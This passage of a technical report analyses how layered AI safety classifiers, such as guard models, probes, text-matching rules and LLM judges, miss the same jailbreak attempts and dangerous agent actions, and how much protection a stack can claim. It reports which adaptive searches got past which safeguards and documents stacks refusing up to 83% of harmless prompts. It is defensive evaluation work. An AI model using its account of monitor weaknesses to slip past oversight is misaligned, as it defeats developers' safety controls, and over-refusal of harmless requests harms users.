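| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs of safeguards did better than the stronger safeguard alone. Against all seven safeguards together, 7 of 300 attempts succeeded, compared with 9 of 300 against the guard model alone. That difference is too small to show whether the other six added any protection.

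Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and performance to interactions among the safeguards. Their own control suggests a simpler explanation for much of it. Two runs against unguarded Vicuna each succeed on about 74% of behaviours, but only about 67% of behaviours succeed in both runs. Counting only the shared successes therefore lowers the success rate by about 7 points, even without safeguards. The gaps for the four pairs are 7 to 9 points.

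This happens because the searches involve luck. If one of two separate searches fails on a behaviour, the prediction excludes that behaviour, even though a single search against the combined pair might well have elicited it. With six searches, there are more chances for one to fail. The study's design can't separate this effect from interactions among the six members of the stack.

Whatever the cause, the prediction was too optimistic on Llama-2 as well. Based on separate tests, the six safeguards should have let through 1.3% together, but the assembled stack let through 6.3%, slightly more than its best member did alone (5.3%). The unguarded model let through 14.7%.

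### The guard model under a different attack

The smaller search got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the larger search. Of the attempts that succeeded against the guard model with only one of the searches, 55 succeeded with the smaller and 6 with the larger. A developer who ran only the larger search would miss this weakness, and would keep the guard model and perhaps discard everything else.

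The number of tries can't explain this, because the more successful search made only a thirtieth as many. Its prompts must have been harder for the guard model to recognise.

The guard model may have helped very little against those prompts. The smaller search succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard, so most of the attempts that failed against the guard model would have failed without it. This comparison may somewhat understate the guard model's effect, since searches against a safeguard could start from prompts that had already worked on the unguarded model. Even so, success rates of 19% with the guard model and 22% without it are too close to support much confidence in it.

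The refusal-priming prompt showed the opposite pattern. It let through 75% under the larger search, no better than having no defense, and 7% under the smaller one, the best result of the seven. The likelihood filter's performance varied even more with the type of attack. It blocked all 100 prompts that contained one fixed, unnatural-looking string but none of the 100 more fluent prompts from the larger search.

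The 2% that got past all seven safeguards comes from the larger search, which the guard model handled well, so it isn't a reliable estimate for an attacker who uses the smaller search.

With the smaller search, two unguarded runs correlated at only 0.30, and difficulty accounted for 48% of the association between safeguards instead of 71%. When Llama-2 was attacked with the larger search, difficulty accounted for 34%. Developers therefore can't assume that the 71% figure applies elsewhere. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend reporting any such measurement with the stack, the attacker and the model that produced it.

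The main result held under the smaller search. Only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded the no-safeguard control, and only by 0.03.

### Four out of five harmless prompts refused

The researchers also tested the safeguards on 100 harmless prompts, each written as a counterpart to one of the harmful behaviours. They counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer, including when Vicuna itself refused. Vicuna refused 8 prompts with no safeguards, and adding any one safeguard brought the total number of false refusals to between 8 and 39.

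When tested alone, several safeguards refused some of the same prompts. They refused 60 different prompts in total, whereas independent refusals would have given about 81. But the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. It also refused 398 of the 400 harmless prompts in a separate set chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals.

The extra refusals come from the two safeguards that change how the model answers, the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator. With both in place, the model can refuse a request that it would have answered with either one alone. The probes' outputs may also change, because the two safeguards alter the process that the probes measure.

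A stack made up only of classifiers that read and block text should not have this problem. Adding one doesn't change the text the others read, so the stack should refuse only the prompts that at least one member refuses. A developer could then predict the total by combining the members' lists of refused prompts.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) gives a more extreme example of interaction. It stacks four defences against attackers who tamper with an AI agent's memory. Wrapping the defences around one another cut one component off from the memory store, and that component failed on every question until the researchers fixed the bug. They noticed the bug because the component crashed, but point out that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

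Vicuna's stack was a poor tradeoff against the larger search. The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding six more safeguards reduced the share of attacks let through to 2% but raised the share of harmless prompts refused to 83%.

These refusal rates are much higher than a developer would see on ordinary traffic, because the benchmark's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The middle-layer probe's threshold was meant to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but the probe blocked 26% of these harmless prompts. A developer who sets thresholds on one kind of traffic can't assume the refusal rate will be the same on another.

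Catching different attacks also conflicts with avoiding false refusals. A safeguard adds few false refusals to a stack if the other safeguards already refuse the same harmless prompts, but it adds all of its own if they refuse different ones. A developer looking for safeguards that disagree about harmful requests may therefore end up with safeguards that disagree about harmless ones too.

### Small models and weak safeguards

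Both models have about 7 billion parameters and are several years old. Each attack uses a single message, so the study can't show how a conversation-level classifier would perform when harm builds up over many turns. It tests two searches separately, whereas a real attacker could try both and use whichever works.

The method also works poorly on strong safeguards, because they miss too few attacks for their misses to be correlated reliably. On Llama-2, the full stack let through none of the 300 attempts, so the researchers could not compare it with the individual safeguards in it. They say that finding a measurement that remains informative for effective safeguards is an unsolved problem.

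Using a small number of runs was also misleading on Llama-2. After two runs, every pair of safeguards was below the no-safeguard control, which appeared to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run lowered the control's average from 0.50 to 0.30, and eight pairs were then above it.

Grading errors are a smaller concern for the main result. One of the researchers labelled 618 of the answers without seeing the automated grader's verdicts, and agreed with the grader on 79% of a random sample of cases where its five judgements were unanimous. Replacing the grader's verdicts with the human labels where they existed lowered the control from 0.62 to 0.59, and no pair without the guard model exceeded the control.

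### How the first version read the evidence

The first version ran the search once for each safeguard and did not compare unguarded runs with each other. It reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 for the same 15 pairs and concluded that safeguards do not fail independently. It also found that difficulty explained most of the association, but still recommended using phi to choose which safeguards to combine. The current version no longer treats the measurements as precise enough to identify near-substitutes.

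Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their experiment created some of the correlation itself. Its searches used the same random numbers, so searches against two safeguards that blocked nothing would repeat each other step by step and obtain the same behaviours. The current version uses separate random numbers for every search.

The result for the full stack changed even more. In the first version, separate tests of the six safeguards without the guard model predicted that 19% of behaviours would get through, but a direct attack on the stack got none through. This suggested that separate tests can make a stack look weaker than it is. In the current version, the direct attack got 57% through, more than the 47% predicted.

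The two versions differ in several ways, so the reversal is hard to attribute to one cause. In the current version, searches against safeguards start from prompts that worked on the unguarded model, which makes a failed search less likely. The researchers also stopped setting thresholds on the same harmless prompts they later used for testing. In a check reported in the first version, that change alone raised the share of behaviours getting past the token-anomaly filter from 35% to 64%. The first version's zero probably reflected the limits of its search more than the strength of the stack.

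### Later work

A search for later studies found no independent replication. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations drawn from 15 defences and 19 attacks, again using single messages. They found that well-chosen combinations substantially improve safety with little loss of usefulness.

That is compatible with a stack refusing 83% of harmless prompts, because the two studies measured different effects on usefulness. Luo and Han compared the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, while Alotaibi and Ahmed counted refusals on prompts close to harmful subjects. Luo and Han also discarded combinations that reduced usefulness too much before testing the rest against attacks. The seven-member stack was not selected this way, and its designers included similar safeguards to compare them.

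Luo and Han did not set out to measure whether the defences miss the same prompts, so their results can't confirm or contradict the correlations. Yang measured correlations, but without an adaptive attacker.

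## Which differences between classifiers make their errors differ?

A developer who wants a second classifier with different weaknesses could buy one from another company, choose a larger or smaller model, train it on different data, use a method other than a language model, or have it read something other than the text. Yang compared some of these options by running several safeguards on the same inputs. Other researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions.

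### Four judges and a set of rules

Yang tested safeguards for AI agents, which are models that use tools, for example to run commands on a computer. The safeguards check each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The test set contained 1,119 proposed actions from three collections. A safeguard should block 560 of them, such as commands that expose passwords or destroy data. It should allow 379 and warn about the other 180. Only the 560 dangerous actions count towards miss rates.

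One safeguard was a set of 174 rules, each matching a particular pattern in the text of the action. The other four were general chat models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards, so the results don't show how well the stack would work under attack.

A safeguard could also send an action to a human for review. Yang calculated every result twice, once counting a review as a catch and once as a miss. GPT-5.5 sent 47 dangerous actions for review, so its miss rate is 1.4% if reviews count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. A developer of chat classifiers faces the same choice when a classifier flags an exchange for later inspection but lets the user read the answer. In the figures below, a review counts as a miss unless stated otherwise, because nothing has yet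 stopped the action.

The rules are a better backup for Opus than Haiku is, even though the two have similar miss rates when tested alone (13.9% of the dangerous actions for the rules and 13.6% for Haiku). Opus missed 61 of the actions. Haiku missed 35 of those 61, a conditional miss rate of 57%, while the rules missed 7, or 11%. Adding Haiku to Opus would therefore cut the number of dangerous actions that get through by a factor of 1.7, and adding the rules would cut it by a factor of 8.7.

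### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses a stack's joint miss rate as the number of equally good, independent layers that would produce it. If n independent layers each miss a share g of the attempts, all of them miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate J and solving for n gives

n = ln J / ln g

For g, Yang uses the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). Opus and Haiku have a geometric mean of 12.2% and a joint miss rate of 35/560, or 6.25%, so the result is ln 0.0625 / ln 0.122, or about 1.3 layers. For Opus and the rules, the result is 2.1 layers, which is above 2 because they missed slightly fewer actions together than independence predicts.

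When two classifiers have different miss rates, the lowest possible layer count is above 1. The classifiers in the earlier example miss 5% and 20% of attempts. If the weaker one misses everything the stronger one misses, their joint miss rate is 5% and their geometric mean is 10%, so they count as 1.3 layers even though the weaker one adds nothing. Two classifiers that each miss 10% and have an error correlation of 0.43 also count as 1.3 layers, but the second one halves the misses.

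To tell such cases apart, Yang reports a floor next to each result. The joint miss rate can't exceed the miss rate of the best layer, so

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln g

The floor is 1.3 for the unequal pair and 1 for the equal pair. Yang also rescales the results so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. On that scale, the unequal pair scores 0 and the equal pair 0.31.

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor | Dangerous actions that all members missed, of 560 |
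|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 1.22 to 1.32 | 1.05 to 1.15 | 35 to 53 |
| GPT-5.5 and one Claude judge | 1.34 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 27 to 32 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 | 32 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 7 to 14 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 |

Four judges together count as fewer than two independent layers, while the rules and a single judge count as about two. The error correlation (phi) was 0.33 to 0.60 between pairs of judges and −0.03 to 0.05 between the rules and a judge.

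### Another vendor

GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge did slightly better than two Claude judges, but the judges weren't run under the same conditions. GPT-5.5 judged 90 actions at a time, while the Claude judges received 10. The GPT-5.5 verdicts also came from an older run whose model version and settings were not recorded.

Yang therefore ran a more careful test on 431 of the dangerous actions, using a judge from a third company, DeepSeek. Pairing DeepSeek with each of the other judges gave between 1.26 and 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude judges. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 gave the lowest result, even though they come from different companies and Yang obtained their verdicts separately. Pairing DeepSeek with the rules gave 1.83 layers.

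A larger panel of judges gave a similar result on a task unrelated to safety. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The error correlations were 0.437 and 0.435 for the two pairs of models from the same family, and averaged 0.389 for pairs from different families. At these correlations, if two classifiers each miss 10% of attempts, the second would miss 49% of the attempts the first missed when both come from the same family, and still 45% when they come from different families.

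In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On Yang's measure, the nine models count as about 2.6 layers.

Kohli uses a different measure, because panels of judges usually decide by majority vote. For k judges with an average error correlation φ,

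effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, that number fell to 1.93. Part of the drop comes from having fewer judges, but the average correlation also rose to about 0.44, because the best judges tended to be wrong on the same hard items.

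The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A simulation of nine independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. Differences in difficulty between items explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the simulated and actual majority votes, a much smaller share than in Yang's study or Alotaibi and Ahmed's. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and items that people agree on can still be hard for language models.

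*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of vendors, uses a slightly different measure. It reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

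Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one, where sharing a base architecture added another 8. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer who bought a classifier built on each model might gain little protection from the second.

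These percentages can't be used as a joint miss rate. A safety classifier that either blocks or passes can be wrong about a harmful attempt in only one way, so two classifiers that both miss it always agree. A stack fails when both miss, and how often that happens depends on whether they are wrong about the same attempts. Still, if models from different companies tend to give the same wrong answers, it would be surprising if their misses were independent.

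Buying a classifier from another vendor may also help by making it less like the model it guards. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Judging whether an answer is correct is different from judging whether it is harmful, but a classifier built from the guarded model could similarly overlook harm that the model failed to recognise.

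### A larger or more capable model

A more capable classifier should miss less, but its remaining misses may be more like those of other capable models. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so the researchers corrected for this:

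similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of attempts, and 4.87% of attempts get past both. The classifiers agree on 89.7% of attempts, meaning they both miss or both catch them. Independent classifiers with the same miss rates would agree on 82%, so the similarity is (0.897 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.43. In this simple case, the similarity equals phi. The full measure also uses the probability that a model assigns to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

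Kim and colleagues found the same trend. On the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions that both missed. They estimate statistically that the figure would be about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate. On that leaderboard, accuracy therefore affected how often models shared errors much more than having the same developer did.

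A developer should still use the better classifiers. Suppose an upgrade cuts both miss rates from 10% to 5% but raises phi from 0.43 to 0.6. The joint miss rate falls from 4.9% to 3.1%, so the stack improves. But the second classifier's conditional miss rate rises from 49% to 62%, so it catches a smaller share of what the first one misses.

The cause of the trend is unclear. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of it. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues also looked at models based on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse.

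Using models of different sizes seems to help only a little. Kim and colleagues report that models of similar size have more correlated errors, other things being equal. But GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, one of Kohli's same-family pairs, still had a higher error correlation than the average for pairs from different families. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of two text classifiers, one about a third the size of the other, and found only a modest improvement over using one of them.

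Changing a model's version can greatly change its miss rate without much changing how far its misses overlap with those of other classifiers. Yang repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Sonnet 5, and with fixed versions of Haiku and Opus. Sonnet's misses fell from 107 to 31, which Yang attributes mostly to the version. Pairs of judges still counted as 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with one judge as 1.88 to 2.18, much as before.

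Yang made this check partly because the main test had not always used the intended model. An older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches Yang sent to Opus 5, and usually the only sign was a field that recorded which model had replied. Developers who measure a stack through a vendor's service should record that field, because they may otherwise measure a different stack without noticing.

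### Another training set or policy

Like the studies of transfer between models, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of shared training data. Yang's and Kohli's judges were general chat models, and outsiders can't tell how much the companies' training data overlap.

Yang also described the task to all the judges with the same prompt template, much as Anthropic used one constitution to train both of its original classifiers. Some of the overlap among the judges might therefore come from the instructions rather than the models.

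Kohli tried changing the judges' instructions. The average error correlation was 0.391 with the original wording, 0.394 with a new wording and 0.399 with the possible answers in reverse order. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. The overlap therefore doesn't depend on one particular wording. But all nine judges received the same instructions each time, so the experiment didn't test whether giving each judge a different policy would reduce the overlap.

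### Another mechanism

A rule matches text and a language-model judge interprets it, so there is some reason to expect them to fail on different actions. In Yang's main results, this difference mattered far more than the choice of vendor. Still, there are several reasons not to conclude that every stack of language models needs text-matching rules.

The rules can be very weak on unfamiliar material. They missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (53%) involving cloud services, databases and similar systems, which they had not been written to cover. They missed only about 6% in each of the other two collections, but developers had tuned the rules on one and had added rules when actions in the other exposed a gap.

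The number of multiplication-equivalent layers doesn't reflect this weakness. Two independent layers count as two whether each misses 50% or 1%, although the joint miss rate is 25% in the first case and 0.01% in the second. A backup that misses 53% of what reaches it reduces the number that get through by less than half, however independent it is. A developer therefore needs the conditional miss rate as well as the number of equivalent layers.

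The near-zero correlations also don't establish that the rules and the judges are independent. Yang tested for independence with the odds ratio, which compares the odds that one safeguard misses an action when the other misses it with the odds when the other catches it. An odds ratio of 1 means independence. Before running the test, Yang decided that it would have to rule out values below 0.5 and above 2 to establish independence. Even that standard would have been loose, because with an odds ratio of 2, two safeguards that each miss 10% of actions would both miss 1.7% of them, compared with 1% if they were independent.

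No pair passed. With reviews counted as catches, three of the four pairs had too few joint misses to pass even if the measured odds ratio had been exactly 1. The rules and Sonnet came closest. With reviews counted as misses, their odds ratio was probably between 0.51 and 1.59, but the result was not significant after correcting for testing four pairs. Yang had also planned an easier test, which required phi below 0.30. All four pairs passed it, but Yang rejected it as too weak because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges whose misses were clearly related, also passed.

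Combining the three collections may have made the rules and judges look more independent than they are. The rules did worst on the cloud collection, where the Claude judges missed least. Combining collections that differ in this way can hide a tendency for the rules and judges to miss the same actions within each one. With reviews counted as catches, the odds ratios between the rules and the judges ranged from 0.7 to 2.2 in the combined data, and from 1.7 to 4.0 after Yang adjusted for the differences between collections. None of the adjusted values is statistically significant, but all four suggest some positive dependence.

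Yang also tested the rules and three judges on 558 risky commands that another team had collected. The rules missed 431 of them, and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. On the scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence, the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The rules still complemented a judge better than another judge did, but the advantage was much smaller than in the main test. Much of the overlap between the rules and the judges came from commands that were hard for all of them.

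### Better rules that added nothing

Improving the rules did not necessarily improve the stack. To measure what an extra safeguard adds, Yang took each possible group of three judges, found the dangerous actions that all three missed, and counted how many of those the extra safeguard caught.

| Extra safeguard | Miss rate alone | Extra actions caught, depending on the three judges |
|---|---|---|
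| The original rules | 13.9% | 17 to 28 |
| The rules with a pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 17 to 28 |
| A fourth judge | 9.8% to 19.1% | 0 to 13 |
| A crude list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 to 3 |

The three Claude judges, for example, together missed 32 dangerous actions. Adding GPT-5.5 would leave 19 of them undetected, while adding the original rules would leave 4.

The cloud pack lowered the rules' own miss rate by a fifth, but it caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. In the cloud collection, it caught 15 additional actions, and all four judges had already caught all 15. The pack was written without using that collection, so the improvement in the rules was real. A developer would improve the stack more by collecting the actions that the judges miss and writing rules for those.

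The crude list was nearly useless alone, yet it caught 2 or 3 actions that three judges had missed. It still isn't a good layer, since the original rules caught many more. But a developer who ranked safeguards by their separate test scores would overvalue the cloud pack and slightly undervalue the crude list.

Classifiers that use different mechanisms can also raise different false alarms. On 246 harmless actions, the rules raised 17 false alarms. GPT-5.5 and the Claude judges each shared at most one of them, so adding the rules to any of these judges would stop about another 7% of the harmless actions. The DeepSeek judge shared six of the 17, all on commands that looked like attempts to steal data or probe a system.

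### Another signal

An activation probe classifies an exchange using the guarded model's internal numbers instead of the text. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with text classifiers on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. When each threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

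They then took a weighted average of the scores from different pairs of classifiers and set a new threshold for each pair, again at 0.1% refusals. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the two text classifiers did together. They chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to test it, so the results look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because giving them equal weight worked nearly as well.

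The improvement shows that the probe has information that the text classifier lacks, but not necessarily that the two miss different attacks. Suppose each classifier occasionally gives a harmless chat a score near 4, so it needs a threshold of 4 to keep refusals at 0.1%. If they rarely do this on the same chats, averaging lowers those high scores, and a threshold of 2.5 might be enough. A jailbreak that scores 3 with both classifiers would get past either one alone or both in a veto arrangement, but the average would catch it. In this example, both classifiers miss the same jailbreak, and averaging helps because they make different mistakes about harmless chats.

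Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is some evidence that it treats harmless requests differently. When they ranked the attacks by each classifier's score, the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. They interpret this as a sign that the probe's errors are more independent. The probe learned from the same kind of examples as the text classifiers, so the difference more likely comes from what it reads or how it calculates a score than from its training data.

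A rank correlation covers all the attacks, most of which both classifiers catch. Suppose two classifiers each miss the same 10 attacks out of 1,000 and rank the other 990 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would be only about 0.03, which suggests they are nearly independent, but the second classifier would catch none of the attacks that the first missed. Two classifiers can also rank attacks similarly overall but miss different ones near the threshold.

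Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many attacks both classifiers missed. To find out whether a probe would help as a separate layer, they could count how many of the text classifier's misses the probe flagged, with each at its usual threshold. If the 1.4% applies to all 7,000 exchanges, the probe missed about 100, which would be enough for a rough conditional miss rate. Anthropic's production system doesn't depend on that rate, because it adds the two scores and has a single miss rate that red-teamers can test directly. The conditional rate would matter to a developer who wanted to let either classifier block on its own and count them as separate layers.

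## How much credit can a stack of classifiers claim?

A developer who has tested a stack still has to decide how much it lowers the estimated frequency of harm. She can choose from at least five rules, which can give joint miss rates that differ more than a thousandfold for the same test results.

Yang's counts show how this happens. In this section, an action that a safeguard refers to a human reviewer counts as caught unless stated otherwise, so some figures differ slightly from earlier ones. Claude Opus and Claude Haiku each missed 59 of 560 dangerous actions, including 29 that both missed. The text-matching rules missed 75, including 7 that Opus also missed. Only 2 actions got past the rules and all four judges.

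### Five rules applied to one set of results

| Rule | Opus and Haiku | Opus and the text-matching rules | All five safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full separate credit | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.0004% |
| One credit, for the best member only | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| Separate credit reduced by a beta factor of 10% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Measured joint miss rate | 5.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Upper 95% bound on the measured rate | 7.0% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
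| Full separate credit, but never below 1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1% |

Where the safeguards have different miss rates, the beta row uses their geometric mean. The measured rows show what the assembled safeguards let through without an adaptive attacker, so a proper attack on the stack might give less favourable results.

Giving each classifier full separate credit means multiplying their miss rates. This is attractive mainly because a developer needs only a test report for each classifier, even if different companies tested them. It also offers a way to reach very low miss rates with imperfect classifiers, which matters if Dung and Mai are right to doubt that any single safety technique can be dependable enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite practical guidance that recommends stacking defences because the defences' mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated.

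Multiplying the separate miss rates gave about the right joint miss rate for Opus and the text-matching rules, but only about a fifth of the measured rate for Opus and Haiku, and about a thousandth of it for all five safeguards. A developer can't tell from separate test reports which of these cases applies to her safeguards. She can find out by counting joint misses, but that count gives her the joint miss rate directly, so she no longer needs to multiply.

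Primatech recommends giving the whole stack one credit when its layers share a common cause of failure. A developer can do this without estimating how much the classifiers overlap, and gains nothing by listing one classifier as two. But this approach gives no credit for adding the text-matching rules to Opus, even though they cut the number of dangerous actions that get through from 59 to 7. A developer who gets no credit for a really different safeguard has less reason to pay for one.

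Even one credit can be too much to claim. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested would qualify for a full credit against one of their two kinds of search and none against the other. A developer who claims a single credit therefore still has to test the classifier with more than one kind of attack.

A beta factor lets a developer claim partial credit for partly dependent classifiers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, similarly adds common-cause and independent failures to show that even a small common cause can account for most joint failures when both barriers are good.

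Beta is hard to choose. The counts for Opus and Haiku give a beta of about 0.46 in the beta-factor formula. The hardware checklist in IEC 61508 goes no higher than 0.10 for two sensors, and the higher field estimates from Norwegian oil and gas installations were 0.11 to 0.20. A developer who used the checklist's 0.10 would claim a joint miss rate of 2.0% for a pair whose actual rate was 5.2%.

Beta can also change when a classifier improves. In the earlier example, romanised Telugu accounted for 2 percentage points of each classifier's 10% miss rate, so beta was 0.2. If retraining halved the miss rate to 5% without improving the handling of romanised Telugu, beta would rise to 0.4. Neither improving the individual classifiers nor adding more of them can get a claim below the limit that Eslamimehr derives for a shared cause.

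A beta measured on classifiers of the same kind can still help with planning, such as deciding whether to build a third classifier. It is less useful for supporting a final claim, because measuring beta for a particular pair requires data on their joint misses, which gives the joint miss rate directly.

The fourth rule is to credit a stack only with what it achieves when tested as a whole. Such a test takes account of overlap, interactions between safeguards and bugs in the serving system, even those nobody anticipated. Yang recommends using correlations to choose promising safeguards and then measuring the complete stack, as do Alotaibi and Ahmed. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that, in earlier research on combining classifiers, measures of diversity were only imperfectly related to the group's accuracy.

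Testing the assembled stack is expensive, though, and the result depends on the skill of the attackers. It applies only to the version tested, so retraining a classifier or changing a threshold can make it outdated. A single result for the whole stack also doesn't show which classifiers are stopping the attacks, which the developer will need to know if one of them fails.

A cap limits the total claim no matter how many classifiers the developer adds. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses one because engineers may have overlooked a shared cause of failure. In the table, a cap of 1% prevents the absurd estimate for all five safeguards, but leaves the estimate for Opus and Haiku about five times too low. A cap is therefore useful only in addition to another rule. A specific cap is also hard to justify for classifiers, which have far less operating history than reactor equipment.

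The best of these options is to base credit on the result for the stack as a whole, using the upper bound rather than the measured rate, and to cap the claim. The cap matters most when a developer wants to extrapolate from a test to attackers with more time or skill than the testers had.

### The tenfold test

If credit is given in factors of ten, a further classifier gets its own credit only if its conditional miss rate (the share it misses of the attempts that all the earlier classifiers missed) is 10% or lower.

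Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, Haiku missed 29 (49%). Adding Haiku therefore halves the number that get through, far short of the tenfold reduction needed for a credit. The text-matching rules missed 7 of the 59 (12%), which reduces the number by a factor of 8.4. This is just short of a credit, but 59 actions are too few to establish whether the rules earn one, because the 95% confidence interval for their conditional miss rate runs from about 5% to 23%.

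The result can also depend on which safeguard comes first. Opus missed 7 of the 75 actions that the text-matching rules missed, or 9.3%, so it passes the test as a backup for the rules. The rules narrowly fail the test as a backup for Opus, even though the same 7 actions get through in either order.

Improving the first safeguard can make the second one lose its credit. In Yang's collection of actions involving cloud services, the text-matching rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, and Claude Sonnet missed 3 of those 46, or 6.5%. With an extra pack of cloud rules, the rules missed only 29. Sonnet missed the same 3, or 10.3% of the 29, so it would lose its separate credit even though no additional dangerous action got through.

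A developer can avoid these oddities by calculating the reduction for the whole stack and rounding down once, at the end. Opus and the text-matching rules let through 7 of 560 actions, an 80-fold reduction, which rounds down to one factor of ten. Opus and Haiku let through 29, a 19-fold reduction, which also rounds down to one. This method is safe but crude, since both stacks get the same credit although one lets through about four times as many actions. Where the risk calculation allows it, the developer should use the measured reduction instead of whole factors of ten.

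The tenfold test is still useful for deciding whether a proposed classifier should count as a layer. The classifier's conditional miss rate should be measured in the stack as it will run, with all the other classifiers in place.

### Verdicts on six pairings

The following verdicts are provisional because nobody has published data on joint misses for most of these pairings. They assume the developer wants separate credit for each layer against the same kind of misuse.

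| Pairing | What the members share | Likely verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers trained on one policy | The policy, usually also the data process and base model | One credit for the pair | Joint misses on attacks that disguise both the request and the answer |
| One model used as both input and output classifier | Everything except the text it reads | One credit | Answers it passes after passing the request |
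| A conversation-level classifier beside both | Much of the text and often the same model | No extra credit for harm within one exchange | Harmful answers that one classifier stops after the others pass them |
| A probe beside a text classifier | Training examples and sometimes labels | Separate credit is plausible but unproven | The share of the text classifier's misses that the probe catches under attack |
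| A rule list beside a learned model | Little by design, but some cases are hard for both | Close to separate credit on familiar material | Results on unfamiliar material and against people who know the rules |
| A cascade | Every block depends on both stages | One credit for the whole cascade | Its overall miss rate under attack |

The closest evidence on input and output classifiers trained on the same policy comes from Anthropic's prototype. Its output classifier missed about a quarter of the successful attacks that reached it, so it doesn't qualify for separate credit. Together, the two classifiers reduced successful attacks by a factor of 28, which is enough for one credit. Writing a separate policy for each classifier might improve this result, but the developer would have to repeat the test before claiming more credit.

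A model that checks both the request and the answer may catch misuse that two identical copies checking only the request would miss, because a disguised request can lead to a plain answer. But if the model can't identify a chemical as dangerous, it will probably miss both the request and the answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed count the guard model in their stack as one safeguard, although it checks both, and that seems right in the absence of a measurement.

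A conversation-level classifier should be assessed differently for harm spread over many turns, because it may be the only layer that detects such harm. In that case, it could receive credit while the input and output classifiers receive none. A developer who added this credit to the credit those classifiers receive for other harm would be combining protection against two different kinds of misuse.

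The probe and text classifier are the most promising pairing of learned classifiers because they worked well together in Cunningham and colleagues' test. The text classifier probably missed fewer than 100 attacks in that test, and the probe would have to catch at least nine in ten of those to qualify for separate credit.

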